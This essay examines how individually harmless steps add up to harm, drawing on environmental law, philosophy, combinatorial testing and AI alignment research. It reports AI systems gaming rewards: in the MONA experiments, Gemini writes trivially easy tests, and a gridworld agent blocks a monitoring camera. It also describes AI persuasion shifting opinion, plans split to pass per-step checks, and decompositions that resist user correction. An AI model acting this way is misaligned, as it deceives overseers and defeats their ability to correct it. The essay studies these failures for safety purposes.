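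Approval after the fact is weaker evidence of consent if the plan has changed the people who give it. Suppose one of the plan's 100 steps gives every household an AI assistant for questions about water. Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes research in which language models rewrote social media posts on contested topics. The models changed which way the posts leaned even when told to preserve their meaning, and simulations suggested this could gradually shift public opinion. Kalla's experiment is a reason to doubt that quiet persuasion has much effect, but ten years is 65 times as long as that experiment lasted.

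Suppose the officials think the plan is equally likely to be good or bad. A good plan has a 90 per cent chance of being popular in year ten, and a bad one has a 20 per cent chance. If the reporter predicts that the plan will be popular, the probability that it is good rises from 50 to 82 per cent. But if the assistants would raise a bad plan's chance of being popular to 80 per cent, the same prediction raises the probability that the plan is good only to 53 per cent.

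Approval can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If six million of the 10 million residents like the plan, approval is 60 per cent. It rises to 70 per cent if one million of those who dislike the plan move away and newcomers who like it replace them. The officials can expose this by asking whether most of today's residents will approve in year ten, wherever they live.

People may also change their minds for good reasons. A villager who dreaded moving might come to love her new house because the roof doesn't leak. If the officials ignored all later approval, they would ignore what she had learned. They could ask whether she would still approve if she knew everything that had influenced her, but this would not help if the influence had also changed how she judges such things.

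Christiano and colleagues suggest separating the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. For example, people in a future without the plan could question the AI about life under the plan and decide how good that life is. The AI would then gain nothing by making people under the plan easier to please. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may want different things from the people whose lives they are judging, which is a serious complication. The judges might give the villager's new house a low score because they would hate to live there themselves.

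### Other campaigns the region might have seen

The officials could also compare people's view with the views they would have reached in other, equally acceptable pasts, which is Christiano and colleagues' test for the paperclip advertisement. The test relies on subtle manipulation being rare, since such manipulation usually happens only when someone has carefully chosen what to do.

Suppose the officials would have considered 1,000 possible campaigns equally fair, and the plan's share of the vote across them follows a bell curve with an average of 47 per cent and a standard deviation of two percentage points. The plan would win after only about 67 of these campaigns. But we would expect the most successful one to bring in between 53 and 54 per cent, so an AI that can predict the results could win by choosing it. The officials can ask, "Would the plan win after most of the campaigns we would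 have considered equally fair?" The truthful answer is "no", so they can discount the vote.

Christiano and colleagues call this only their best current guess, and say that making it precise "presents a ton of complications". Comparing campaigns is relatively easy if the AI chose between them, but harder if a drilling company wrote its own advertisements, because the AI must then work out what the company might have done instead. They think it fairly plausible that this problem would remain even if AIs answered every narrow question honestly.

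The company might also use an AI more capable than the officials' AI. The officials' AI may then detect that someone is trying to influence the voters but be unable to identify any of the options the company's AI considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the officials' AI could still work out how things might have gone otherwise, using the same general reasoning it uses to predict the effects of the company's efforts, but they call this "plausible but far from certain".

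The views people would form in most possible pasts can also be misleading, as in the example of the atmospheres that slowly damage people's judgement. Christiano and colleagues therefore allow an exception. If one situation is much closer than the rest to the conditions people are adapted to, the AI may trust the views people form there over the average. For the vote, that situation might be a campaign without AI-written leaflets or chatbots. The researchers do not extend the same trust to what would have happened by default, because that may include someone else's manipulation.

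The comparison also depends on which campaigns are on the list. In research described by the Oxford Internet Institute, different language models tended to push posts in similar directions. If similar models wrote all 1,000 campaigns, most of the campaigns might share the same bias, and comparing one with the average would not reveal it.

A campaign may also be unusual because it is the only one to tell voters something important. Suppose only one of 1,000 campaigns mentions that contaminated water will kill 400 people unless someone replaces the old mains. If the plan wins only after that campaign, its victory will look as suspicious as the paperclip enthusiast's conversion. The officials would have to ask whether the campaign gave voters a true and important fact that the others left out.

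## Small steps whose effects add up

Even if the region votes for the water plan after a fair campaign, officials must still approve its 100 steps, and they may well do so one at a time. Suppose they ask about each step, "Is the chance that this step causes a disaster below 0.1 per cent?" and get a truthful "yes" every time. If each risk is only just below the limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 9.5 per cent. The officials would probably have refused that risk if they had been told the total.

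If 100 answers each show that a different risk is below 0.1 per cent, together they show only that the total risk is below 10 per cent, the sum of the separate limits. The total may be no more than 0.1 per cent if all 100 risks come from the same cause, such as one large earthquake.

The result also depends on how the AI divides the plan. A step with a 5 per cent risk of disaster fails the test. If the AI presents the same work as 52 stages with equal and independent risks, each stage has a risk just under 0.1 per cent, so it passes. An AI that searches for plans the officials will approve may therefore tend to find plans with many small steps. To keep the total risk of a 100-step plan to 0.1 per cent, the officials would have to limit each step's risk to about one in 100,000, and longer plans would need a stricter limit.

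Effects other than risk can also add up. Suppose that each of 40 new wells lowers the water table under the marsh by 2 centimetres, and that the marsh dries out if the water table falls by more than 50 centimetres. Together the wells lower it by 80 centimetres, so the marsh dries out. If the officials ask of each well, "Would this well dry out the marsh on its own?", the answer is "no" 40 times. If they ask, "Would the marsh survive if we left out this well?", the answer is again "no" 40 times, because the other 39 wells still lower the water table by 78 centimetres.

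This is a cumulative effect, which matters only as the sum of many small contributions. It resembles the sorites argument about the wetland, but the 50-centimetre limit is exact, so vagueness is not the cause.

### Seventy hectares at a time

Environmental lawyers know a version of this problem as project splitting. Since the 1980s, EU law has required an environmental impact assessment, a study of likely effects on people and nature, before authorities approve any project likely to affect the environment significantly. For many types of project, member states may exempt projects below a certain size. The exemption spares small projects the cost of an assessment, but a developer can also avoid one by dividing a large project into several small ones.

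Ireland set its limits at 70 hectares for planting new forest, 100 for converting land to another use and 50 for extracting peat. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, argued that Ireland had set these limits without considering the location of projects or their combined effect. The European Court of Justice agreed in its 1999 judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland*.

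To guard against developers splitting up projects, the forestry limit counted any adjacent land that the same developer had planted in the previous three years, but not land planted by anyone else. In principle, 30 developers with 69.9 hectares each could have planted all 2,097 hectares of Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog of great scientific interest, without any assessment.

The Commission also described the Burren, a limestone landscape in the west of Ireland with rare plants and many archaeological remains. A 1996 survey had found 59 newly cleared sites there, averaging just over four hectares each and covering 256 hectares in total. Farmers had levelled the rock with bulldozers and sown grass, and the survey recorded the loss of holy wells and ancient field systems. Ireland replied that the survey was incomplete and that some 250 hectares were insignificant in an area of about 30,000. That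 is less than 1 per cent, so even the total effect of many small steps can look small compared with a large enough area.

A single project can also grow past a limit. At Clonfinane Bog, a company began extracting peat in 1994 from an area of less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. By the time someone asked in 1996 whether it needed one, the workings covered more than 50 hectares. Ireland did not dispute that peat projects in the country had never undergone an assessment.

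Ireland mainly argued that the Commission had shown only that developers could abuse the limits, not that any had. The court held that showing they could was enough, because the fault lay in the wording of the law and assessments are meant to prevent damage. A state may exempt small projects, but if its limits exempt practically every project of a certain type, the exempted projects must be unlikely to have significant effects when "viewed as a whole". The state must also make sure that nobody can get around the law by splitting projects.

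The Commission lost on sheep farming, and the reason matters to anyone who wants to ask about a total. It said that intensive sheep farming had seriously degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland, far more than the land cleared in the Burren. Ireland called it absurd to make a farmer seek consent whenever he wanted a few more sheep. The court accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment, but found that the Commission had not shown it was a "project" in the legal sense. The ruling therefore left out the largest cumulative effect in the case, because the individual contributions were too ordinary for the law to count.

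EU law now requires authorities to consider how a project's effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025) describes how Ireland also examines some projects case by case instead of relying on size alone. If the officials approved the 40 wells one at a time under a rule like the EU's, the assessment of the 26th would show that it brought the total to 52 centimetres. But the first 25 would already have passed and used up the whole margin, leaving none for a village that needed a well later.

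### Nobody's job to add up

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The act contains little detail about what a study must cover. For most of its history, that detail came from the courts and from rules issued by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body.

From 1978 to 2020, and again from 2022 through 2024, these rules required agencies to consider how a project would affect the environment when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). This went further than a rule covering only existing and approved projects, because the study of the first well would also have to include any reasonably foreseeable later wells.

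US law also forbids agencies from artificially splitting one project into parts, which is called segmentation. One test is whether each part has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building without the others. A reservoir with no pipe leading out of it fails this test, so the agency must study the reservoir and the pipe together. But each of the 40 wells would be useful without the other 39, so the test would not stop an agency from treating them as separate projects. Only the duty to consider cumulative effects would require the agency to study the wells' effects together.

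The Supreme Court greatly weakened that duty on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had not fully studied the additional drilling at one end or the refining at the other. A lower court held that it should have, but the Supreme Court reversed, 8–0. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarises the holding as saying that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway. An agency may still have to study distant effects of the project itself, such as pollution that flows many miles down a river, but courts must largely defer to the agency's decision about how far its study should extend.

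The case was about the drilling and refining that a railway would make possible at either end, and did not decide what agencies must do about many small projects of the same kind. Kranz and Perls think the decision still makes it doubtful that courts will require a study of cumulative effects, because the court put so much weight on the single proposed project. They also think it makes separate projects harder to distinguish from a single project that an agency has split up. The justices assumed that other agencies would study the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls object that the court gave no evidence for this, and that most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time. Every agency could then report truthfully on its own part without anyone adding up the effects.

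The government-wide rules are also gone. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order they were based on, and the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew them effective that April. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026. The council concluded that it had no power to bind other agencies without the president's order, and dismissed predictions of environmental damage as speculative. It had already advised agencies in February 2025 to avoid the concept of cumulative effects when revising their own procedures.

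According to the law firm Pillsbury, those procedures are now the main framework for studies under the act, which remains in force. An agency can still choose to add up the effects of many projects, but whether it must do so now depends far more on its own rules. A court is also less likely to overrule an agency that doesn't add them up.

### The self-torturer

Splitting a project is often a way to deceive someone else, but a person can also end up badly off by taking a series of small steps with full knowledge of each. In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he seems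 to have good reason to take the money. But the high settings are agonising, and when he reaches them, he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

If he could question a truthful reporter, he might ask every week, "Will I notice any difference if I turn the dial up once?" Each of the 1,000 answers would be "no."

One reply to the puzzle is that some steps must increase the man's pain, even if he can't tell which. If every setting felt exactly like its neighbour, setting 0 would feel exactly like setting 1,000. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argued in 2006 that a version of the story in which no step perceptibly increases his pain therefore contradicts itself. He might detect an increase indirectly, by comparing two neighbouring settings with a third. For example, he might be unable to tell 500 from 501, but find that 501 feels worse than 480 while 500 feels the same as 480. Frank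 Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested in 1997 that differences between neighbouring settings would show up statistically if he reported his pain many times at each.

Suppose we measure the man's pain by how much he would pay to get rid of it, and this amount grows with the square of the setting, reaching $20 million at 1,000.

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
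| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million gain |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million loss |

On these figures he should stop at setting 250, because the next step would bring in $10,000 but add pain equivalent to $10,020. He can't learn this by comparing 250 with 251, but he could estimate it by trying some widely spaced settings beforehand and drawing a curve through the results.

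Quinn would not accept the table as a solution, because it gives each setting a fixed value. He thought the man could reasonably prefer each setting to the one before it, because of the money, and also prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000. No set of fixed values fits both preferences. Quinn advised choosing a sensible stopping point at the start and keeping to it. When the man gets there, one more step will look as attractive as ever, but Quinn held that this gives him no reason to abandon the plan, because he foresaw it when he made the plan.

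Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offered a different solution in 2012. The man wants money and a life without much pain, and the second aim is vague. No single step prevents him from achieving it, so he is never required to stop at any particular setting, only to stop somewhere before the pain ruins his life, just as someone writing a book may take any given day off but not every day.

The officials can use Quinn's advice without settling this dispute. Before they approve the first well, they can set a limit on how far all the wells together may lower the water table, and refuse to reconsider it just because the next well is so small. They have less excuse than the self-torturer for going too far, because instruments can detect a 2-centimetre change that nobody would notice. But like him, they may be unable to go back, because if pumping has made the land sink, closing the wells will not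 necessarily raise it again.

### A thousand harmless torturers

The self-torturer suffers from his own mistakes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered what happens when each small step affects other people. He imagined 1,000 torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch 1,000 times. Each turn increases the victim's pain imperceptibly, but by the last turn the pain is severe. All of the torturers plainly act wrongly. They then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain perceptibly worse.

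Parfit did not think this excused the torturers. He thought an act that harms nobody on its own may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also thought that pain may get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice, in which case each torturer does harm his victims. If pain simply adds up, a torturer who adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of 1,000 people does as much harm in total as one who inflicts all of that pain on a single person.

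Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that people rarely need a special principle about sets of acts. If enough presses together cause a noticeable change, he said, one of them must cause a noticeable change by itself, and each torturer risks making that press. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that this doesn't follow, because an outcome can change gradually without any one act making a noticeable difference. On Kagan's view, the officials can ask the reporter how likely a single well is to cause a noticeable change, while on Parfit's they have to ask whether the well is one of a group that does the damage.

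Parfit's question is hard to answer because someone has to say which wells form the group. The 40 wells and a well in another country also dry out the marsh "together", though the foreign well has nothing to do with it. To exclude such cases, Parfit proposed that the group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Saving the marsh would require leaving out at least 15 of the 40 wells, but any 15 would do, and there are about 40 billion ways to choose them. The definition does not pick out one group, so "Is this well in the group that dries out the marsh?" has no clear answer, even though the reporter knows what every well does.

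The officials can still ask a clear question, "Will these 40 wells together dry out the marsh?" If the answer is yes, they know that at least 15 must go, but not which ones. They will have to decide that on other grounds, such as cost or need.

### Choosing who decides tomorrow

Christiano and colleagues themselves rely on a long series of small steps. In their chain of delegation, each person looks one day ahead and chooses who should decide next, and the AI acts on what the last person would want. The candidates come from the possible worlds the AI is considering, such as one where it locks the door tonight and one where it does not. The user will usually choose a version of herself from one of these worlds, but she may pick someone wiser or a machine.

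When the AI acts, the whole chain is only a prediction. The user can answer for herself today, but the AI has to predict what tomorrow's delegate would say. Christiano and colleagues think the AI can do well enough without guessing a distant person's opinions in detail if it keeps people safe and preserves their ability to act once they have decided what they want.

They assume that this is possible, that people are content for AI systems to wait in the meantime, and that both the AI and the people in the chain can reason fairly well. They acknowledge that even then, the process may go badly wrong if people "introduce small errors at each step". They consider the risk reasonable and essentially inevitable, because anyone who hopes to reach good conclusions in old age already depends on the same "bucket brigade" of daily choices. People with an AI can be as cautious about changing as people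 without one.

How serious the risk is depends on what happens to each error afterwards. If each daily choice had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of an error that nobody ever corrected, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 97 per cent. But many errors are smaller, and people correct some of them. Suppose each day's choice moves a person's values by one unit. After ten years, she will typically be about 60 units from where she started if the direction is random, and about 3,650 units away if it is always the same. If she also corrects a tenth of her accumulated error each day, she will never be more than ten units away, even if the direction is always the same.

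An error can be corrected only if somebody later in the chain recognises it. The self-torturer at setting 1,000 knows he has made a terrible mistake, because his dislike of pain has not changed. But a person whose values have shifted a little every day may look back from the end and approve of every step. In that case, the last delegate would approve and the AI would get no warning.

The comparison with ordinary life shows that the chain introduces no new kind of danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is the same size. In ordinary life, nobody chooses tomorrow's self from among thousands of candidates. Suppose the AI offers the user 1,000 equally trustworthy versions of tomorrow's self, and her impression of each is wrong by a random amount. Her favourite will be the one she overrates most, on average by more than three times the typical error. If one version has a flaw that makes people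 trust her, the user is likely to pick that one. Christiano and colleagues recognise this danger in a footnote and suggest that someone who suspects it might prefer to delegate to a range of people instead of a single favourite.

They also concede that it is "not at all clear" whether the chain leads anywhere good, though they think the same is true of life without AI. That is an answer to someone who would reject the chain as risky without having a safer alternative, but it is less help to someone who wants to know today whether this particular chain will end well.

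### What the officials must know to ask about the total

The self-torturer could have avoided his mistake by asking himself one question, "Would I rather be at setting 1,000 with the money or at 0 without it?" He can answer it because he knows what pain is and what money is for. A person at the start of a chain of delegation can't compare herself with the last delegate this way, because if she could judge the last delegate's views, she would not have needed the chain. She can still ask about plain facts, such as whether anyone in the chain has been drugged or imprisoned.

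The officials are somewhere between the two. They can detect the damage to the marsh, which 40 answers about individual wells did not reveal, with a single question, "Will the plan's wells together lower the water table under the marsh by more than 50 centimetres?" A truthful "yes" is enough, even if they don't know how water moves through the rock or what each well contributes.

But to ask this question, the officials must already suspect that the water table matters and decide what to include in the total. Suppose the plan has only 20 wells, which lower the water table by 40 centimetres, while farmers outside the plan are about to drill ten more of the same kind. The answer about the plan's wells is "no", but the marsh dries out anyway. The Irish forestry limit left the same gap by counting each developer separately. The officials can close it by asking how far the water table will fall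 from all causes.

Officials also have to choose a period and a starting point. If the water table is still falling when the plan ends, a question about year ten will miss the later decline. If they ask every year whether it will drop by more than 10 centimetres in the next 12 months, it could drop by 8 centimetres a year for a decade and the answer would be "no" each time. Measuring every year against the level before the plan began prevents this, provided that later officials keep the original figure and don't treat the lower level as normal.

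The officials also need a threshold when they ask about risk. If the plan has a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the honest answer to "Will the plan cause a disaster?" is still "no", because that is the more probable answer. But the answer to "Is the chance of a disaster above 1 per cent for the plan as a whole?" is "yes". The officials must also define "disaster", because a series of small losses may never include an event that anyone would call a disaster.

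The officials could avoid naming the quantity by asking, "Is there anything that no single step changes by more than 1 per cent, but that the whole plan changes by more than 20 per cent?" This question is useful only if they restrict it to things the region already monitors, because some trivial quantity will always fit if anything measurable counts. If the region monitors 500 things, from river levels to household debt, a "no" means that none of them changes in this way, and after a "yes" nine more yes/no questions are enough to find one that does. The officials might discover that small changes in tariffs, fees and land rents will together push many households into debt, even though none of the officials had thought to ask about debt. They would not discover the loss of something that nobody has measured, such as the holy wells of the Burren before the survey.

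A total also has to include every way the steps affect the outcome. Adding up what each step would do on its own gives the right answer for the wells, but it leaves out any damage that two steps cause only in combination.

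## Harmful combinations of harmless steps

In the 1980s, many people took terfenadine, an antihistamine, for hay fever. An enzyme in the gut and liver turns almost all of it into another compound before it can reach the heart. Ketoconazole, a drug for fungal infections, blocks that enzyme. Most patients could take either drug safely, but in some who took both, terfenadine built up in the blood and disturbed the heartbeat, occasionally fatally. A doctor who asked about each drug separately would not have learned of this danger.

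An interaction effect is one that appears only when two or more steps are combined. Suppose step 31 of the water plan switches the treatment works to a new disinfectant, and step 58 gives the old mains a plastic lining. The disinfectant is harmless in ordinary pipes, and the lining is harmless with today's disinfectant. But the new disinfectant slowly dissolves the lining and releases a poison that makes 3,000 people ill.

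If h is the number of people who fall ill, the size of the interaction is

h(both) − h(disinfectant only) − h(lining only) + h(neither) = 3,000 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3,000.

Each of the 40 wells lowered the water table by 2 centimetres, so the officials could have found the damage by adding up the separate effects. That method would fail here because the separate effects add up to zero.

One kind of question that failed for the wells works here. If the officials ask of each step, "Would the plan make nobody ill if we left this step out?", the answer is "yes" for steps 31 and 58 and "no" for the other 98. But if two other steps also poison the water when combined, leaving out any single step still leaves a harmful pair in place, so the answer is "no" for all 100 steps.

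### Counting the combinations

The officials could ask about every combination separately. The table shows how long this would take one person who asks a question every 30 seconds for 2,000 hours a year.

| Steps in each combination | Combinations among 100 steps | Time to ask about all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 41 hours |
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 months |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 16 years |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 314 years |

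If the order of the steps also matters, there are twice as many pairs and 120 times as many sets of five.

A computer program could ask the reporter the questions and show the officials only the "yes" answers. At 1,000 questions a second, it would take 21 hours to ask about every set of five steps and almost 550 years to ask about every set of ten. Whether the officials can check every combination therefore depends on how many steps it takes to cause harm.

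### How many conditions a failure needs

Similarly, computer programs often fail only when several conditions hold at once. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a recalled medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing each setting separately could have missed this failure.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a scientific database that NASA was developing, and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, added network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed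 at most a given number of conditions to occur.

| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
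| Collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions. If harmful combinations in the water plan are similar, the officials can ignore sets of ten. But checking only pairs would not be enough, since 30 per cent of the web server's failures needed at least three conditions.

The figures have weaknesses. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and researchers had deliberately planted the errors in the collision-avoidance system. For the browser and the server, it was sometimes unclear whether a condition in a bug report was necessary for the failure. The researchers counted these unclear conditions, so the largest numbers may be too high. But a failure that needs eight unusual conditions may not have happened yet, so it would not be in the reports.

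Earlier checks also change which faults remain. About a quarter of the browser's faults needed three or more conditions to trigger them. If developers had first removed every fault that a single condition could trigger, that share would have risen to a third. An AI whose plans must pass a check of each step will likewise tend to propose plans whose remaining faults involve combinations of steps. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use may have this effect on software, though faults in the medical devices already on sale generally needed fewer conditions than faults in the browser and server still in development.

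It is also unclear how well findings about software apply to a water supply. Programs consist largely of explicit conditions, most of them simple. In a sample of 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software, 94 per cent depended on only one or two variables. Nobody writes down the conditions under which a lining dissolves or a wetland dries out, and there is no comparable count of how many causes must combine to produce such events.

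### Ten versions of one plan

Testers don't need a separate test for each combination, because every test covers many combinations at once. Suppose a device has three switches, each of which can be on or off. Any two switches have four possible settings, so there are 12 pairs of settings to check. Four tests cover them all:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
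| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The saving grows with the number of switches. Kuhn and colleagues give a set of 13 tests that covers every setting of every three switches out of ten, whereas testing every setting of all ten would take 1,024. The number of tests needed is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of switches, v is the number of positions each has, and t is the number of switches in each combination. Adding switches therefore requires few extra tests, but covering larger combinations requires many more.

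This method could help the officials because a ten-year plan rarely goes entirely as intended. A new reservoir may be safe only if the builders also finish its spillway, so the danger comes from carrying out one step and cancelling another. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to carry out some of the steps and cancel the rest, but the officials can check every pair of steps by asking about only ten versions of the plan.

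The first version is the full plan. Each step then appears in exactly four of the other nine versions, and no two steps appear in the same four. This is possible because there are 126 ways to choose four versions out of nine. Any two steps appear together in the full plan, and each appears without the other in at least one version because their sets of four differ. At least one version contains neither step, because two sets of four cover at most eight of the nine versions.

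If the officials ask whether each version would flood a town and get ten "no" answers, no pair of conditions is enough by itself to cause a flood. A flood that needs three conditions could still go unnoticed. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* (updated in 2024) calls tests of all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive" but adds that such tests don't guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, as they easily could over ten years of building.

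### Asking about sets of steps

If the full plan would make people ill, the officials will want to know which steps are responsible. They can ask about any set of steps, "Does this set contain a combination that makes people ill?" Because n yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities, finding one harmful pair among 4,950 takes at least 13 answers, and one harmful triple among 161,700 takes at least 18.

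*Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) describes a method that comes close to these minimums. Suppose a plan has eight steps, and steps 3 and 6 are harmful together. The officials already know that the whole plan makes people ill.

| Steps in the set | Harmful combination? | What the officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | The harm needs at least one of steps 1 to 4 |
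| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | They can drop steps 1 and 2 and still have the harm |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | Step 3 is part of the combination |
| 3, 7, 8 | No | Step 3 needs at least one of steps 4, 5 and 6 |
| 3, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | The other step is 6 |

Five answers are also the minimum, since there are 28 possible pairs and four answers can distinguish only 16.

With 100 steps, the method takes at most seven questions for each step in the harmful combination, so at most 14 for a pair and 35 for a set of five. The officials don't need to know the size of the combination in advance. If the plan contains several harmful combinations, the method finds one of them. The officials can then change one of the steps in that combination, ask whether the revised plan still makes people ill, and repeat the method if it does.

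Questions of this form come from laboratory work. A chemist who mixes several chemicals in a test tube can see whether any react, but not which ones. In genome sequencing, biologists use such tests to work out how pieces of DNA fit together. Mathematicians represent the chemicals as points and draw a line between any two that react, forming a graph. If reactions can involve three or more chemicals, the structure is called a hypergraph.

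*Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* (Angluin and Chen, 2004) shows how to find every reacting pair of chemicals with a number of questions proportional to m log n, where m is the number of reacting pairs and n is the number of chemicals. As long as not too many pairs react, no method can do much better. If exactly ten pairs of steps in the water plan are harmful, finding all ten takes at least 101 answers, compared with 4,950 if the officials ask about each pair separately.

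These savings depend on using each answer to choose the next question. Austhof, Reyzin and Tani (2025), in *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries*, study the case where all the questions must be submitted in one batch. They cite an earlier proof that for an arbitrary graph, the number of questions must then grow at least as fast as m² log n or n², whichever is smaller. For ten harmful pairs, m² log n is ten times m log n. Researchers have found smaller batches that work for combinations scattered at random, but the harmful combinations in a carefully designed plan may well follow a pattern.

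### When small combinations hide a large one

Angluin and Chen proved in 2006 that if all the harmful combinations contain the same number of steps, r, the number of questions needs to grow only in proportion to the number of harmful combinations. But their bound also contains a factor of 2⁴ʳ, which grows 16-fold with each extra step per combination.

The cost rises much more steeply if the combinations differ in size. If the largest has two more steps than the smallest, the number of questions can grow with the square of the number of harmful combinations, and if it has four more, with the cube. In the worst case, where pairs hide a set of r steps, the number is at least about

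(2m/r)^(r/2).

Suppose the officials have to make five decisions, such as which pump, pipe and disinfectant to use, and have 20 options for each. Any two options for the same decision clash, which makes 950 bad pairs. One particular combination of five options, one for each decision, also poisons the water. The answer is "yes" for any set that contains two pumps, so asking about such a set reveals nothing about the poison. A set with one option per decision tests only one of the 3.2 million possible combinations. The officials might have to ask about nearly all of them, and the formula gives a similar figure of 2.8 million.

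However, this result applies only if the officials must ask the same kind of question every time. A test tube can show only whether something in it reacts, but a reporter can answer other questions. The officials could ask, "Does the poisonous choice use one of these ten pumps?" They can identify the pump with five questions of this kind, and all five options with 25. If they only want to know whether one finished plan will poison the water, they need to ask only one question.

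The number of questions can also stay moderate for large combinations, even if the officials ask only about sets. *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) gives an efficient method for cases where no step belongs to more than one harmful combination. The method needs roughly as many questions as there are steps, multiplied by a power of that number's logarithm.

### Two innocent subquestions

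Harmless parts can also combine badly in Christiano's proposal, in which a team splits a difficult question into simpler ones. In his example, someone on the team first asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. Someone then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem innocent, and a well-meaning person could answer either.

If the team acts on the second answer, it will pursue a fixed description of the user's values instead of following the user's instructions. The description may be wrong, and the best behaviour according to it may be to resist the user's attempts to correct it. This could happen even though nobody asked for a system that resists correction or intended any harm.

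Making each member of the team more reliable would not help, since nobody made a mistake. Christiano thinks that the people running such a system would need not only to be sensible but also to recognise and avoid the kinds of optimization that lead to this behaviour, which he expects will require theoretical progress. With a truthful reporter, they could ask whether the team will still accept correction after acting on the answers, but they would have to know that this was the danger.

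### Removing the reason to combine steps

An AI may also combine harmless steps because its training rewards the result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI to act in ways that earn a high score. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers would not have wanted. *MONA* calls reward hacking multi-step if at least two steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the score.

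In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards.

It therefore has a reason to take a step that is useful only because of what it will do next. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + overseer's approval.

The overseer approves an action if it seems likely to be useful later, without seeing its results. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer understands how each step helps. The AI gains nothing by preparing a later trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

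In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and received a reward if they were correct. It then wrote a program and received a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Neither an easy test nor a program that passes its tests is wrong in itself. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests that the model had not seen. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve.

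In another experiment, an AI in a simple simulated world was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the AI learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, which earned the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in only one box, as intended.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms this contrast using data released with the original code. With an ideal overseer, the AI cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training and never after MONA. In small trials with an overseer that had itself been trained, the best version also prevented all cheating, but the AI did the intended task in only 11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent under the ideal overseer.

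MONA also prevents an AI from learning good strategies that no overseer would understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems. It also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of computing them.

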